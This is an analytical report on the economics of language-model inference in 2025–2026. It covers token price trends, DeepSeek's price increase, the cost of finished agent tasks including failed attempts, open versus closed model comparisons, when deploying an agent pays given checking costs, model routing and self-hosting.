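| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | Open | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 0.20 | 1.20 |
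| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 5.00 | 25.00 |

On 22 September OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, below DeepSeek's off-peak rates, according to Yotta Labs (2026). DeepSeek was still cheaper for cached input, at $0.003 compared with Luna's $0.01. By late 2026 a buyer could no longer assume that the cheapest model was open-weight, though list prices don't show which model is better value for a given task.

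### Why earlier estimates were so much higher

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch's estimates of the fall range from 10 to 1,000 times a year. They think their own estimates are lower because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models write, leave out the first year of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

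Epoch AI has since moved close to their view. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) estimates that the price falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Epoch acknowledges in a footnote that the earlier estimate ignored reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to models tuned to benchmarks.

Its best example comes from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, the price of each token must have risen about threefold. Changes in the price per token can therefore understate or overstate how fast the cost of a given level of ability is falling.

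Epoch also warns that even 5 to 10 times may be too high. Much of the fall comes from small models distilled from larger ones, which tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest and seem more brittle. If a distilled model matches last year's leader on GPQA Diamond but fails on unfamiliar work, the price of a GPQA score has fallen further than the price of the ability it is meant to measure. A short science quiz would not reveal a weakness like Luna's poor recall on long documents. Epoch adds that the decline could slow, because models below some number of parameters probably can't do general agent work well.

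### What happened in 2026

The newest estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 13 each year. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a fall of about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026.

Zhu built a price index of the kind that statisticians use for computers. It combines list prices with an ability scale based on 64 benchmarks and estimates how the price of constant ability changes from month to month. The 95% confidence interval for the annual fall runs from 10% to 59%. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks the scale includes. Excluding six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated annual fall to 29%, with a confidence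 interval that includes zero.

Zhu and Epoch probably disagree mostly because they measure different things. Epoch tracks the lowest cost of completing a task, while Zhu averages the price per token across all models on sale. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because even the lowest price per token among models above the median ability of January 2025 fell by only 37% a year. That level of ability was already fairly cheap, which fits the slow fall in price that Gundlach and colleagues found for low scores. Zhu also couldn't establish any decline in the price per completed task, but this doesn't refute Epoch, because Zhu's data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

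The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference over two years. For a task that costs $100 today:

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price falls 10 times a year | $10 | $1 |
| Price falls 5 times a year | $20 | $4 |
| Zhu's index, 40% a year | $60 | $36 |
| Customer keeps the same model | $93 | $87 |

The last two rows assume that the task always takes the same number of tokens. The last row uses Zhu's finding that the list price of a given model falls by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the saving therefore goes to customers who switch models, and those who always switch to the most capable model may still pay more each year.

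Prices also fall in jumps. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in two months: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when small versions of GPT-5 did. From January to July 2026 the index rose by an estimated 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. OpenAI's large cut to Luna's price came only at the very end of that period.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also finds an uneven decline. Token prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for flagships. However, Du groups models by price, so a model that falls below $5 per million input tokens no longer counts as a flagship. This partly explains the lack of a clear trend in that group.

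### DeepSeek raises its prices

On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek, the best-known discount seller, raised its prices and began charging double at busy times. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, quotes the company's reason, which was "to allocate resources more reasonably." The old rates below come from DeepSeek's earlier price page and the new ones from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, in dollars per million tokens:

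| Model and token type | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Flash, output | 0.28 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| V4-Flash, new input | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.0028 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| V4-Pro, output | 0.87 | 1.98 | 3.96 |
| V4-Pro, new input | 0.435 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.0036 | 0.022 | 0.044 |

Output prices rose by 2.3 to 4.7 times. The price of cached input for V4-Pro rose by six to twelve times, which raises the cost of running agents most. Peak rates apply for 35 hours a week, during the Chinese working day, so an American customer working office hours pays the off-peak price.

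For V4-Pro, the rise was mostly the end of a promotional discount. Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing* lists an output price of $3.48 at launch in April, and the price tracker *LLM API 公開価格* recorded the 75% discount in May. The new peak rate was 14% above the launch price, and the off-peak rate was 43% below it. V4-Flash had cost $0.28 since launch, so its rise was an increase over the launch price, although DeepSeek had released a much better version two weeks earlier.

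Rising costs are unlikely to explain the price increase for V4-Flash. The host Doubleword listed output from the same version at $0.18, though with limited capacity for immediate replies. DeepSeek's stated reason and its peak pricing suggest that it was short of computing power and raised prices to ration it.

The rise also made an existing set of weights more expensive to use. By early September, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* no longer listed DeepSeek as a host of the April version of V4-Pro, and the lowest blended price was $0.59, more than three times the lowest price before the rise. Gundlach and colleagues found similar increases when cheap hosts dropped old models, and excluded them from their data because they don't reflect a loss of efficiency. That is reasonable for measuring technology, but it makes the price history look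 smoother than it was for customers.

Less than a month after the rise, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and $1.20 at peak. DeepSeek (2026) says that the new model outperforms V4-Pro and that a more efficient design allowed the lower price. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* notes that V4.1-Flash trails the best closed models on hard reasoning. If V4.1-Flash does match V4-Pro, the off-peak price of that level of ability fell nearly sixfold in five months, from $3.48 in April to $0.60 in September, although it more than doubled from $0.87 in May to $1.98 in August.

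DeepSeek had planned to move all V4-Pro customers to the new model but dropped the plan, according to Yotta Labs, so V4-Pro remained on sale. In November, most of its eight hosts charged $3.96 for output, the same as DeepSeek's peak rate, according to DeepInfra (2026). DeepInfra itself charged the least, $2.60, but Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists its average cost per benchmark task as $2.98, two-thirds more than DeepSeek's $1.77.

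## What does a finished agent task cost?

V4-Pro on DeepInfra shows that a low price for output doesn't guarantee a cheap task, because customers also pay for input and for failed attempts. Agents read far more than they write, and they reread most of that input many times.

### The bill for one attempt

Sellers charge separately for new input, cached input and output, so the bill for one attempt has three parts:

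cost of an attempt = (new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

Some sellers, including Anthropic, also charge for storing text in the cache.

Because the harness resends the whole conversation with every call, the input grows quickly. If the conversation starts with s tokens and every call adds another a tokens, then n calls read a total of

n × s + a × n(n − 1)/2

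tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so long attempts cost disproportionately more than short ones.

Take the agent that fixed the shop's 29 February bug in about thirty calls. Suppose the conversation starts with 20,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500. At K3.1 Pro's launch prices, rounded to the cent, the bill is:

| | 30 calls | 60 calls |
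| --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 78,000 tokens, $0.16 | 138,000 tokens, $0.28 |
| Cached input | 1.39 million tokens, $0.28 | 4.60 million tokens, $0.92 |
| Output | 15,000 tokens, $0.15 | 30,000 tokens, $0.30 |
| Total | $0.58 | $1.50 |
| Total if nothing comes from the cache | $3.09 | $9.78 |

Cached input is the largest item in both columns, even though a cached token costs a fiftieth as much as an output token. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the bill by 2.6, or by 3.2 without a cache.

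Real agents show the same imbalance between input and output. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance work, about 97% of the tokens were input. One pass through the test cost between $0.78 and $2.98 with open-weight models. The same number of tokens would have cost about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's list prices, before any discount for caching.

### Where coding agents spend their tokens

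The most detailed measurements come from Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 attempts. Every model used the same open-source harness, OpenHands. An average attempt used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question.

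For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers divided each attempt into five stages, from setup to final checks. Cached input was the largest cost in every stage, and it rose steadily as the conversation grew. Sudden jumps in cost came from calls that added new content, such as opening a file or running the tests.

The cost of the same task can vary widely from one attempt to the next. On average, the most expensive of a model's four attempts at a bug cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates rose slightly between the cheapest attempt and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

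This makes it hard to quote a price in advance. Experts' estimates of how long each bug would take a person only weakly predicted token use, and 6.7% of the "under 15 minutes" bugs used more tokens than the average bug in the "over an hour" group. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to inspect the code and estimate the tokens they would need, the estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. For two older Claude models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the job.

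Some models also use many more tokens than others for the same work. Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from 2025, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5, and had the lowest success rate of the eight models tested. It also used more tokens than GPT-5 on the 230 bugs that every model fixed, so hard bugs don't fully explain the difference. On the 100 bugs that no model fixed, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on the bugs that every model fixed, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more.

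A low token price can therefore mislead. If GPT-5 needed a million tokens to fix a bug and Kimi-K2 needed 2.5 million, Kimi-K2's price per token, averaged over all three kinds, would have to be less than 40% of GPT-5's for it to be cheaper. Open-weight models are often priced well below this kind of break-even point. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of general agent work, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost $0.07 per attempt, compared with $0.63 for Opus.

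### What failures add

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. The customer pays c for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they are back where they started. The expected cost E of getting the job done is therefore

E = c + (1 − p) × E

which simplifies to

E = c / p

An agent that costs $1 an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $4 per completed task on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol et al., 2025) introduced this measure. The measure assumes that the customer can spot a failure at no cost, which is rarely true of real work, and that every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

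The second assumption fails badly in practice. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents three attempts at each of 284 tasks, such as writing tests or explaining how a program behaves. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's own harness, succeeded in 43.5% of attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all three attempts on about 8% of tasks (0.435³ ≈ 0.08), but it did so on 29%. GPT-5.4 must have been very reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others, so retrying a failed task helps much less than the formula implies.

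Dividing total spending by the number of tasks solved still gives a fair average cost for the tasks a model can do, but not the cost of the remaining ones. In the same study, an attempt cost about $0.35 with Gemini 3 Flash, which succeeded around 15% of the time, and $1.90 with GPT-5.4, which succeeded around 40% of the time on the tasks included in the cost analysis. That is $2.33 per success for Gemini and $4.75 for GPT-5.4. Gemini costs less per success, but a customer who needs all the tasks done can't achieve that by paying for more Gemini attempts.

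Failed attempts also tend to cost more than successful ones, because the agent keeps trying until something stops it. If a success costs c₁ and a failure costs c₂, the formula becomes

E = c₁ + c₂ × (1 − p) / p

In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs took four times as long as successful ones and cost 1.27 times as much. The difference can be far larger on much longer tasks.

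### Open-weight and closed models on the same tasks

The simplest way to remove the effect of failures is to compare two models only on tasks that both always complete, as AISI did in its July 2026 hacking study. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28.

AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other hosts. In August, DeepSeek introduced peak rates that are up to twelve times its old ones. At those rates, the V4-Pro task would cost at most about $3.40, still little more than a quarter of Opus 4.5's cost. But tasks that both models always solve are the easy ones, where paying for a stronger model makes least sense.

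A newer test covers much harder work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours each on 77 tasks, including repairing scientific software and rebuilding a program from examples of its output. The last column below divides each model's total cost by the number of tasks on which it earned at least 95% of the marks:

| Model | Weights | Cost per attempt | Tasks solved, out of 77 | Cost per solved task |
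| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent Hy4 | Open | $3.71 | 15 | $19 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $18.83 | 12 | $121 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $32.09 | 17 | $145 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $67.60 | 32 | $163 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $397.16 | 37 | $827 |

An attempt with Kimi K3 cost less than half as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol solved nearly twice as many tasks, so the cost per solved task was almost the same. Sol also solved many tasks that K3 couldn't, so it is the better buy for anyone who needs those tasks done.

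There are two reasons to be cautious about Hy4's very low cost. Several of the researchers work for Tencent, which makes Hy4. The three-hour limit also held down Hy4's bill. It was the slowest model, at 141 seconds per step, so it made only about 79 calls before time ran out and never built up a long, expensive history.

All of these costs are too high because the researchers applied no discount for caching. The discount would lower costs most for models with long histories, so it could change the ranking of models with similar costs.

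Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. Across all the models, the first, second and third hours accounted for 18%, 31% and 51% of spending. This is close to the 11%, 33% and 56% that would be expected if calls came at a steady rate and each call's cost was proportional to the length of the conversation so far. Most of the successes came in the first hour, so spending per solved task was about eight times as high in the third hour as in the first.

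Other tests found larger savings from open-weight models. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), GLM-5.3-flash matched the best closed models at writing rules that detect cyberattacks, for less than a tenth of the cost, though it needed more than the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages. On the office tasks of *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Chinese open-weight models offered the best value among low-cost models, while the closed model Claude Fable 5 completed the most tasks (97.7%).

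*Same Context, Different Agents* (October 2026), a study of data-analysis agents, reports the widest cost difference. An attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46, over 150 times as much as one with a GLM model, which cost at most $0.055. These are costs per attempt, so they don't account for how much more Astra got done.

The harness can affect the cost of a task as much as the model does. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all ten software flaws for $8.58, or $0.86 per flaw, when run in one harness. In another, with the same weights, it found five for $49.34, or $9.87 per flaw.

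### Are agents getting more expensive relative to people?

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks agents can complete when cost is not a constraint. If each advance costs much more than the last, agents could be capable of a week's work long before anyone can afford to use them for it.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that they might be. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The horizon is measured in the hours a person would need, so an agent that spends $20 on a job that takes a person two hours has an hourly cost of $10, even if it finishes in five minutes.

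Ord estimated these costs from a chart that METR published with its report on GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's time horizon grows as its spending limit rises. A straight line represents a human engineer at about $120 an hour. The models' curves climb steeply, then flatten.

At the cheapest points on their curves, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. Near the top, where extra spending barely helped, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350, almost three times the human rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model, o1.

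Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A comment beneath it links to a longer reply to Ord, also posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, which uses METR's records of individual attempts instead of the chart. For each model, the reply takes the tasks near its 50% time horizon that it had solved, and divides the cost of the tokens by what a person would have charged. This ratio was about 3% for current frontier models and had not risen as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

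The reply also explains why Ord's numbers are so much higher. On tasks that take a person one to two hours, GPT-5's successful attempts cost a median of $1.29. But on METR's chart, GPT-5 needs a spending limit of over $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. Using the midpoint of 1.5 hours, the first method gives $0.86 an hour and the second gives at least $6.70.

The discrepancy comes from how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to successes and failures on tasks of every length, then finds the length at which the success rate is 50%. When GPT-5 solves some tasks of four hours or more, the curve shifts and the 50% point moves up. A $10 limit matters mainly because it pays for those long tasks. Ord's method therefore divides the budget for a long task by the length of a shorter one. According to the reply, this overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64,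 depending on the model.

That objection is convincing, but the 3% figure has its own selection problem. It covers only successful attempts, at a task length where about half fail, and the successes were probably on cheap tasks. If failures cost the same as successes, including them would double the figure to 6%. If they cost 6.6 times as much, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on the three-hour tasks, the figure would rise to about 23%. The author acknowledges the problem and relies more on the trend than on the level. Counting failures raised the median noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed it little for most other models.

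Another simplification may instead overstate the cost. METR recorded only the total number of tokens, so the reply prices every token at the average of the model's input and output prices, which is $5.63 per million tokens for GPT-5. If 97% of the tokens were input, the true average would be $1.51, even before any discount for cached input. The reply reports that the approximation was reasonable on a few tasks with exact records, but it may not hold more generally.

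The author also tested what happens if companies refuse to spend more than a set share of the cost of paying a human to do the task. With a limit of one thirty-second, the length of task that agents could complete with a 50% success rate still doubled roughly every three months, about as fast as with no limit. This test is the strongest evidence against Ord's conclusion, because it counts over-budget attempts as failures.

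### Tasks beyond an agent's reach

Even if an agent is cheap for tasks at its time horizon, it can be very expensive for longer ones. In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) used a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, an idea from Ord. In this model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Stakenborg concluded that lower prices can't do much to extend the range of tasks for which agents are economical, because the number of retries grows so quickly with task length.

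The conclusion depends on how steeply success falls. Suppose an attempt costs $4 for each hour that a person would need, or about 3% of a $120 wage. The table compares the assumption in *Agent Economics* with a milder one, in which doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, close to what METR measured for Kimi K2:

| Length of task | Person | Agent, constant chance of failure per hour | Agent, odds halve with each doubling |
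| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | $120 | $8 | $8 |
| 2 hours | $240 | $32 | $24 |
| 4 hours | $480 | $256 | $80 |
| 8 hours | $960 | $8,192 | $288 |

Under the steeper decline, the person becomes cheaper than the agent for tasks between four and eight hours long. Under the milder one, the agent still costs less than a third as much as the person at eight hours. Both columns assume retries are independent, so they probably understate the cost of the longest tasks.

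Some work has no clear finish, so its cost is better judged by how much improvement a budget buys. For such work, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than agents. In its example, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, each 1% gain in speed took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised entry, and that agents had made only small contributions so far. Here extra spending does seem to bring smaller and smaller gains, as in the flattening curves that Ord described.

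### Why the newest models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues mainly found that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. They also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold each year. This range is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark.

The two trends are compatible because the record-holder keeps changing. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next point on the benchmark takes 100 times as much inference, the new record-holder costs ten times as much to run as the old one did.

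The LessWrong reply is also compatible with a rising cost per task. Suppose the best agent handles one-hour tasks for 3% of a $120 hourly wage, or $3.60. If time horizons double every four months, the best agent a year later handles eight-hour tasks. If it still costs 3% as much as a person, each of those tasks costs $28.80, which is eight times as much as before, though the agent is just as good value.

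Longer tasks can't fully explain the rising costs, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running the same benchmarks each year. The extra money paid for more reasoning and larger models, which scored higher on the same questions. The range of growth rates they found is wide enough to support either side of the dispute. If frontier costs per task rise 18-fold a year while tasks get eight times longer, an agent's cost relative to a person's rises 2.25-fold a year, from 3% to 77% in four years. If costs rise only threefold a year, agents quickly get cheaper relative to people.

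The price of each token can rise too. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* cites an OpenRouter analysis that found GPT-5.5 cost customers 49% to 92% more than its predecessor in actual use. Its shorter answers did not fully offset the higher list price.

GPT-6 Astra is a more extreme case. On the 77 long tasks, it cost almost six times as much per attempt as GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because of its higher token price, since it used only 18% more tokens. Before any discount for caching, Astra cost about $25,400 more than Sol for the whole set and solved five more tasks, or roughly $5,100 per extra task. At $120 an hour, $5,100 would pay for about 42 hours of an engineer's time.

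## When does it pay to deploy an agent, and on which model?

Whether GPT-6 Astra's extra tasks are worth $5,100 each depends on what a person would have charged for them and how long someone spends checking the agent's work. Benchmarks leave out this checking time.

### A rule for a single task

Suppose a company lets an agent try a task once. The attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p. A person then checks the result, at a cost of v, and redoes the task at a cost of H if the agent got it wrong. The expected cost is

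a + v + (1 − p) × H

Without the agent the task costs H, so the agent pays when

a + v < p × H

The right-hand side is the human work the agent is expected to save. The table applies the rule with H = $120 and v = $20. The attempt costs are close to what AISI paid for Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July 2026, but the other figures are illustrative.

| Success rate | Attempt | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
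| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $15 | $20 | $24 | $59 |
| 70% | $6 | $20 | $36 | $62 |
| 70% | $0.28 | $20 | $36 | $56 |
| No agent | | | | $120 |

All three agents roughly halve the cost of the task. Cutting the price of an attempt by 95%, from $6 to $0.28, lowers the total cost by only 9%, because most of the total already came from checking the work and redoing failed attempts. Once tokens are cheap, whether an agent saves money depends on those two costs.

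The more expensive of two models is the better buy if its extra cost per attempt is less than its extra success rate times H. Here each percentage point of success is worth $1.20, so the $15 model's ten extra points are worth $12. That justifies paying $9 more than for the $6 model, but not $14.72 more than for the cheapest. At DeepSeek's August peak rates, though, the $0.28 attempt would cost up to $3.40, and the cheapest model's total would almost equal the $15 model's.

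### Professional work and the cost of checking it

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes ($361 at typical wages) to complete a task and 109 minutes ($86) to check a model's version.

GPT-5's attempts cost about 76 cents each, 474 times less than the expert's $361. But graders preferred its work to the expert's only 39% of the time. After paying for the checks and for experts to redo the rest, a company would have spent just 15% less than without the model. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have raised the total cost by about 11%. It would have raised the cost even if its tokens were free, because it would have saved an average of $45 of expert work per task (12.5% of $361), while each check cost $86.

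These models are old, but the result of the calculation depends heavily on the buyer's standards. The calculation counts GPT-5's work as a failure unless graders preferred it to the expert's. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated most of its answers acceptable and about 29% bad or catastrophic. If the company redid only those bad or catastrophic answers, at most 18% of all tasks, the average cost would fall to about $150, 2.4 times cheaper than using the expert alone.

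A company can estimate the cost of an attempt quite easily. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five bug fixes. A single 11-cent trial on a new task predicted the task's cost under other instructions and settings with a typical error of 36%. The success rate is harder to estimate. If an agent succeeds on 70% of 50 trial tasks, the standard error is about six points, which is worth nearly $8 in the example above, more than the $6 cost of an attempt.

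Smékal also found that replacing a full specification with a short description raised spending by 29.7%. That is roughly 17 cents on the average 56-cent run at the highest reasoning setting, or about five seconds of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Saving tokens is therefore a poor reason to write a longer brief, but raising the success rate could be a much better one. Smékal saw no such effect, though K3 almost always solved four of the five bugs anyway. On GDPval's harder tasks, GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length.

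### Can another model do the checking?

A second model can review an agent's work and send it back for correction. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents on command-line tasks averaged 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt with one round of review, and 65.6% at $0.61 with two. If a correct result is worth $120, the extra 2.9 points are worth $3.48 per attempt, far more than the $0.14 they cost. But the effect varied widely between models. The second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

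This kind of review raises p, but v stays the same unless the company trusts the reviewing model enough to skip the human check. Skipping it may be reasonable for some work. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. For code, a good set of automatic tests can make most checks almost free.

Where people still have to check agents' work, agents can easily produce more than the reviewers can read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that adding agents doesn't add reviewers, and that shallow review becomes a rational choice when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote.

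### Errors that nobody notices

The rule so far assumes that the checker catches every failure. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, drop that assumption and include a probability of detection and a loss from failure. If the checker catches a failure with probability q, and an unnoticed failure costs L, then the expected cost becomes

a + v + (1 − p) × (q × H + (1 − q) × L)

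If the checker catches 90% of failures and each missed one costs $1,000, the totals for the three agents rise to $77, $88 and $83, making the $15 model the cheapest. Each point of success is then worth $2.08 instead of $1.20. If a missed failure costs $5,000, none of the agents saves money. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people doing the work also make mistakes that nobody notices.

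The same formula shows when checking is worthwhile. A check costs v and turns some expensive unnoticed failures into ordinary repairs, so it pays when

(1 − p) × q × (L − H) > v

With an 80% success rate and a $1,000 loss, the benefit of checking is $158, far more than the $20 it costs. But an employee who personally feels only $200 of that loss would gain just $14.40 from checking and might well skip it. Huang and colleagues analyse this conflict between employee and employer. In their model, a small difference in someone's ability to spot errors can switch them abruptly from careful checking to none. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as agents improve. In this example, it costs the company more than it saves once the success rate passes about 97.5%.

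*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this pressure will grow, because cheaper computing keeps making automation cheaper while expert checking stays scarce and expensive. Companies can, however, check only some of an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors lead to further errors. When the expected harm from one action is roughly a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

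### Sending easy steps to cheap models

A company can also save money by dividing one job between models. According to *Planner-as-Router* (2026), a frontier model costs 5 to 25 times as much per token as a small one, and the usual approach is a cascade, which tries the cheap model first and calls the expensive one when the cheap one's confidence is low. The paper instead has the agent assign a model to each subtask while it plans the job. Compared with using a frontier model throughout, this cut the cost by 44% and accuracy by 2.9 points.

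Under the deployment rule, the router is worth using on a $120 task only if an attempt costs more than about $8, assuming success falls by the same 2.9 points. That fall loses an average of $3.48 of completed work per attempt, while the router saves $6.60 on a $15 attempt and $2.64 on a $6 one. An older router tested in *AgentRouter* (2026) cut costs by 31.4% and kept 94.2% of the frontier model's completed tasks. On the $15 agent, it would save $4.71 per attempt but lose $5.57 of completed work.

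Using a cheaper model for the wrong step can also cost more than it saves. *Agentic Routing* (2026) warns that a cheap step may create repair work later, so researchers should judge a router by the finished task. Switching models also loses the cache. Halfway through the thirty-call bug fix, the new model would have to read about 50,000 tokens as new input, which would cost 10 cents at K3.1 Pro's launch price, compared with 58 cents for the whole fix.

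Simple routing may be good enough. For coding work, *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) recommends starting with a table of which model does best on each kind of task. Choosing models from the table gave about 83% of a perfect router's performance, at almost no extra cost.

A cascade, which tries a cheap model first and an expensive one on its failures, works best where checking is automatic. Suppose the $15 model can solve everything the $0.28 model can, plus another 10% of tasks. With a human check after each attempt, the cascade costs $55, barely less than the $56 for the cheap model alone. If free tests replace the human checks, the cascade costs $29, compared with $36 for the cheap model alone and $39 for the expensive one.

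### Running open weights on one's own hardware

With an open-weight model, a company can pay for hardware instead of tokens. The cost per million output tokens is then

hourly price of the hardware × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × output tokens per second)

The hardware costs the same when it sits idle, so the result depends heavily on traffic. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured this on rented Nvidia H100 chips at $6.98 an hour each. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024:

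| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of the lowest cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0 |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.2 |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.0 |

At 100 requests a second, the typical wait for the first word was 2.6 seconds, so a company with impatient customers would have to run at a lower load and pay well above the lowest cost. Across all the models Patil tested on this hardware, the cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25.

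Patil compares these costs with those of frontier models at $12 or more per million output tokens. This makes self-hosting look too attractive, because a small model can't replace a frontier model. GPT-6 Luna is a more realistic comparison. Patil's requests had two input tokens for each output token, so Luna would have cost $0.70 per million output tokens, including input. To match that, the company would need a little over ten requests a second around the clock, or about a million a day, and it would still have a much weaker model. Patil turned off caching, so real costs could be lower.

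Large models need far more hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that Kimi K2 needs sixteen Nvidia A100 chips, which cost $240,000 and can produce 507 million tokens a month. Spread over three years, the hardware alone costs $13 per million tokens, more than the $10 that Moonshot charged for output from the much better K3.1 Pro at launch. Producing 507 million tokens takes about 176 hours, so running the chips at full speed around the clock would cut the cost to about $3 per million. Patil criticises the study for assuming full speed during working hours, which few companies achieve.

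Self-hosting can save a great deal at very high volume. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that would cost about $6 million a year through a closed model's API and about $200,000 on the company's own hardware. The hardware figure excludes engineers and on-call staff. If the system needed five engineers at $120 an hour, they would cost roughly $1.25 million a year, and the company would still save over $4.5 million. A company with a tenth of the traffic would spend more on the same five engineers than the $600,000 it would pay for the API.

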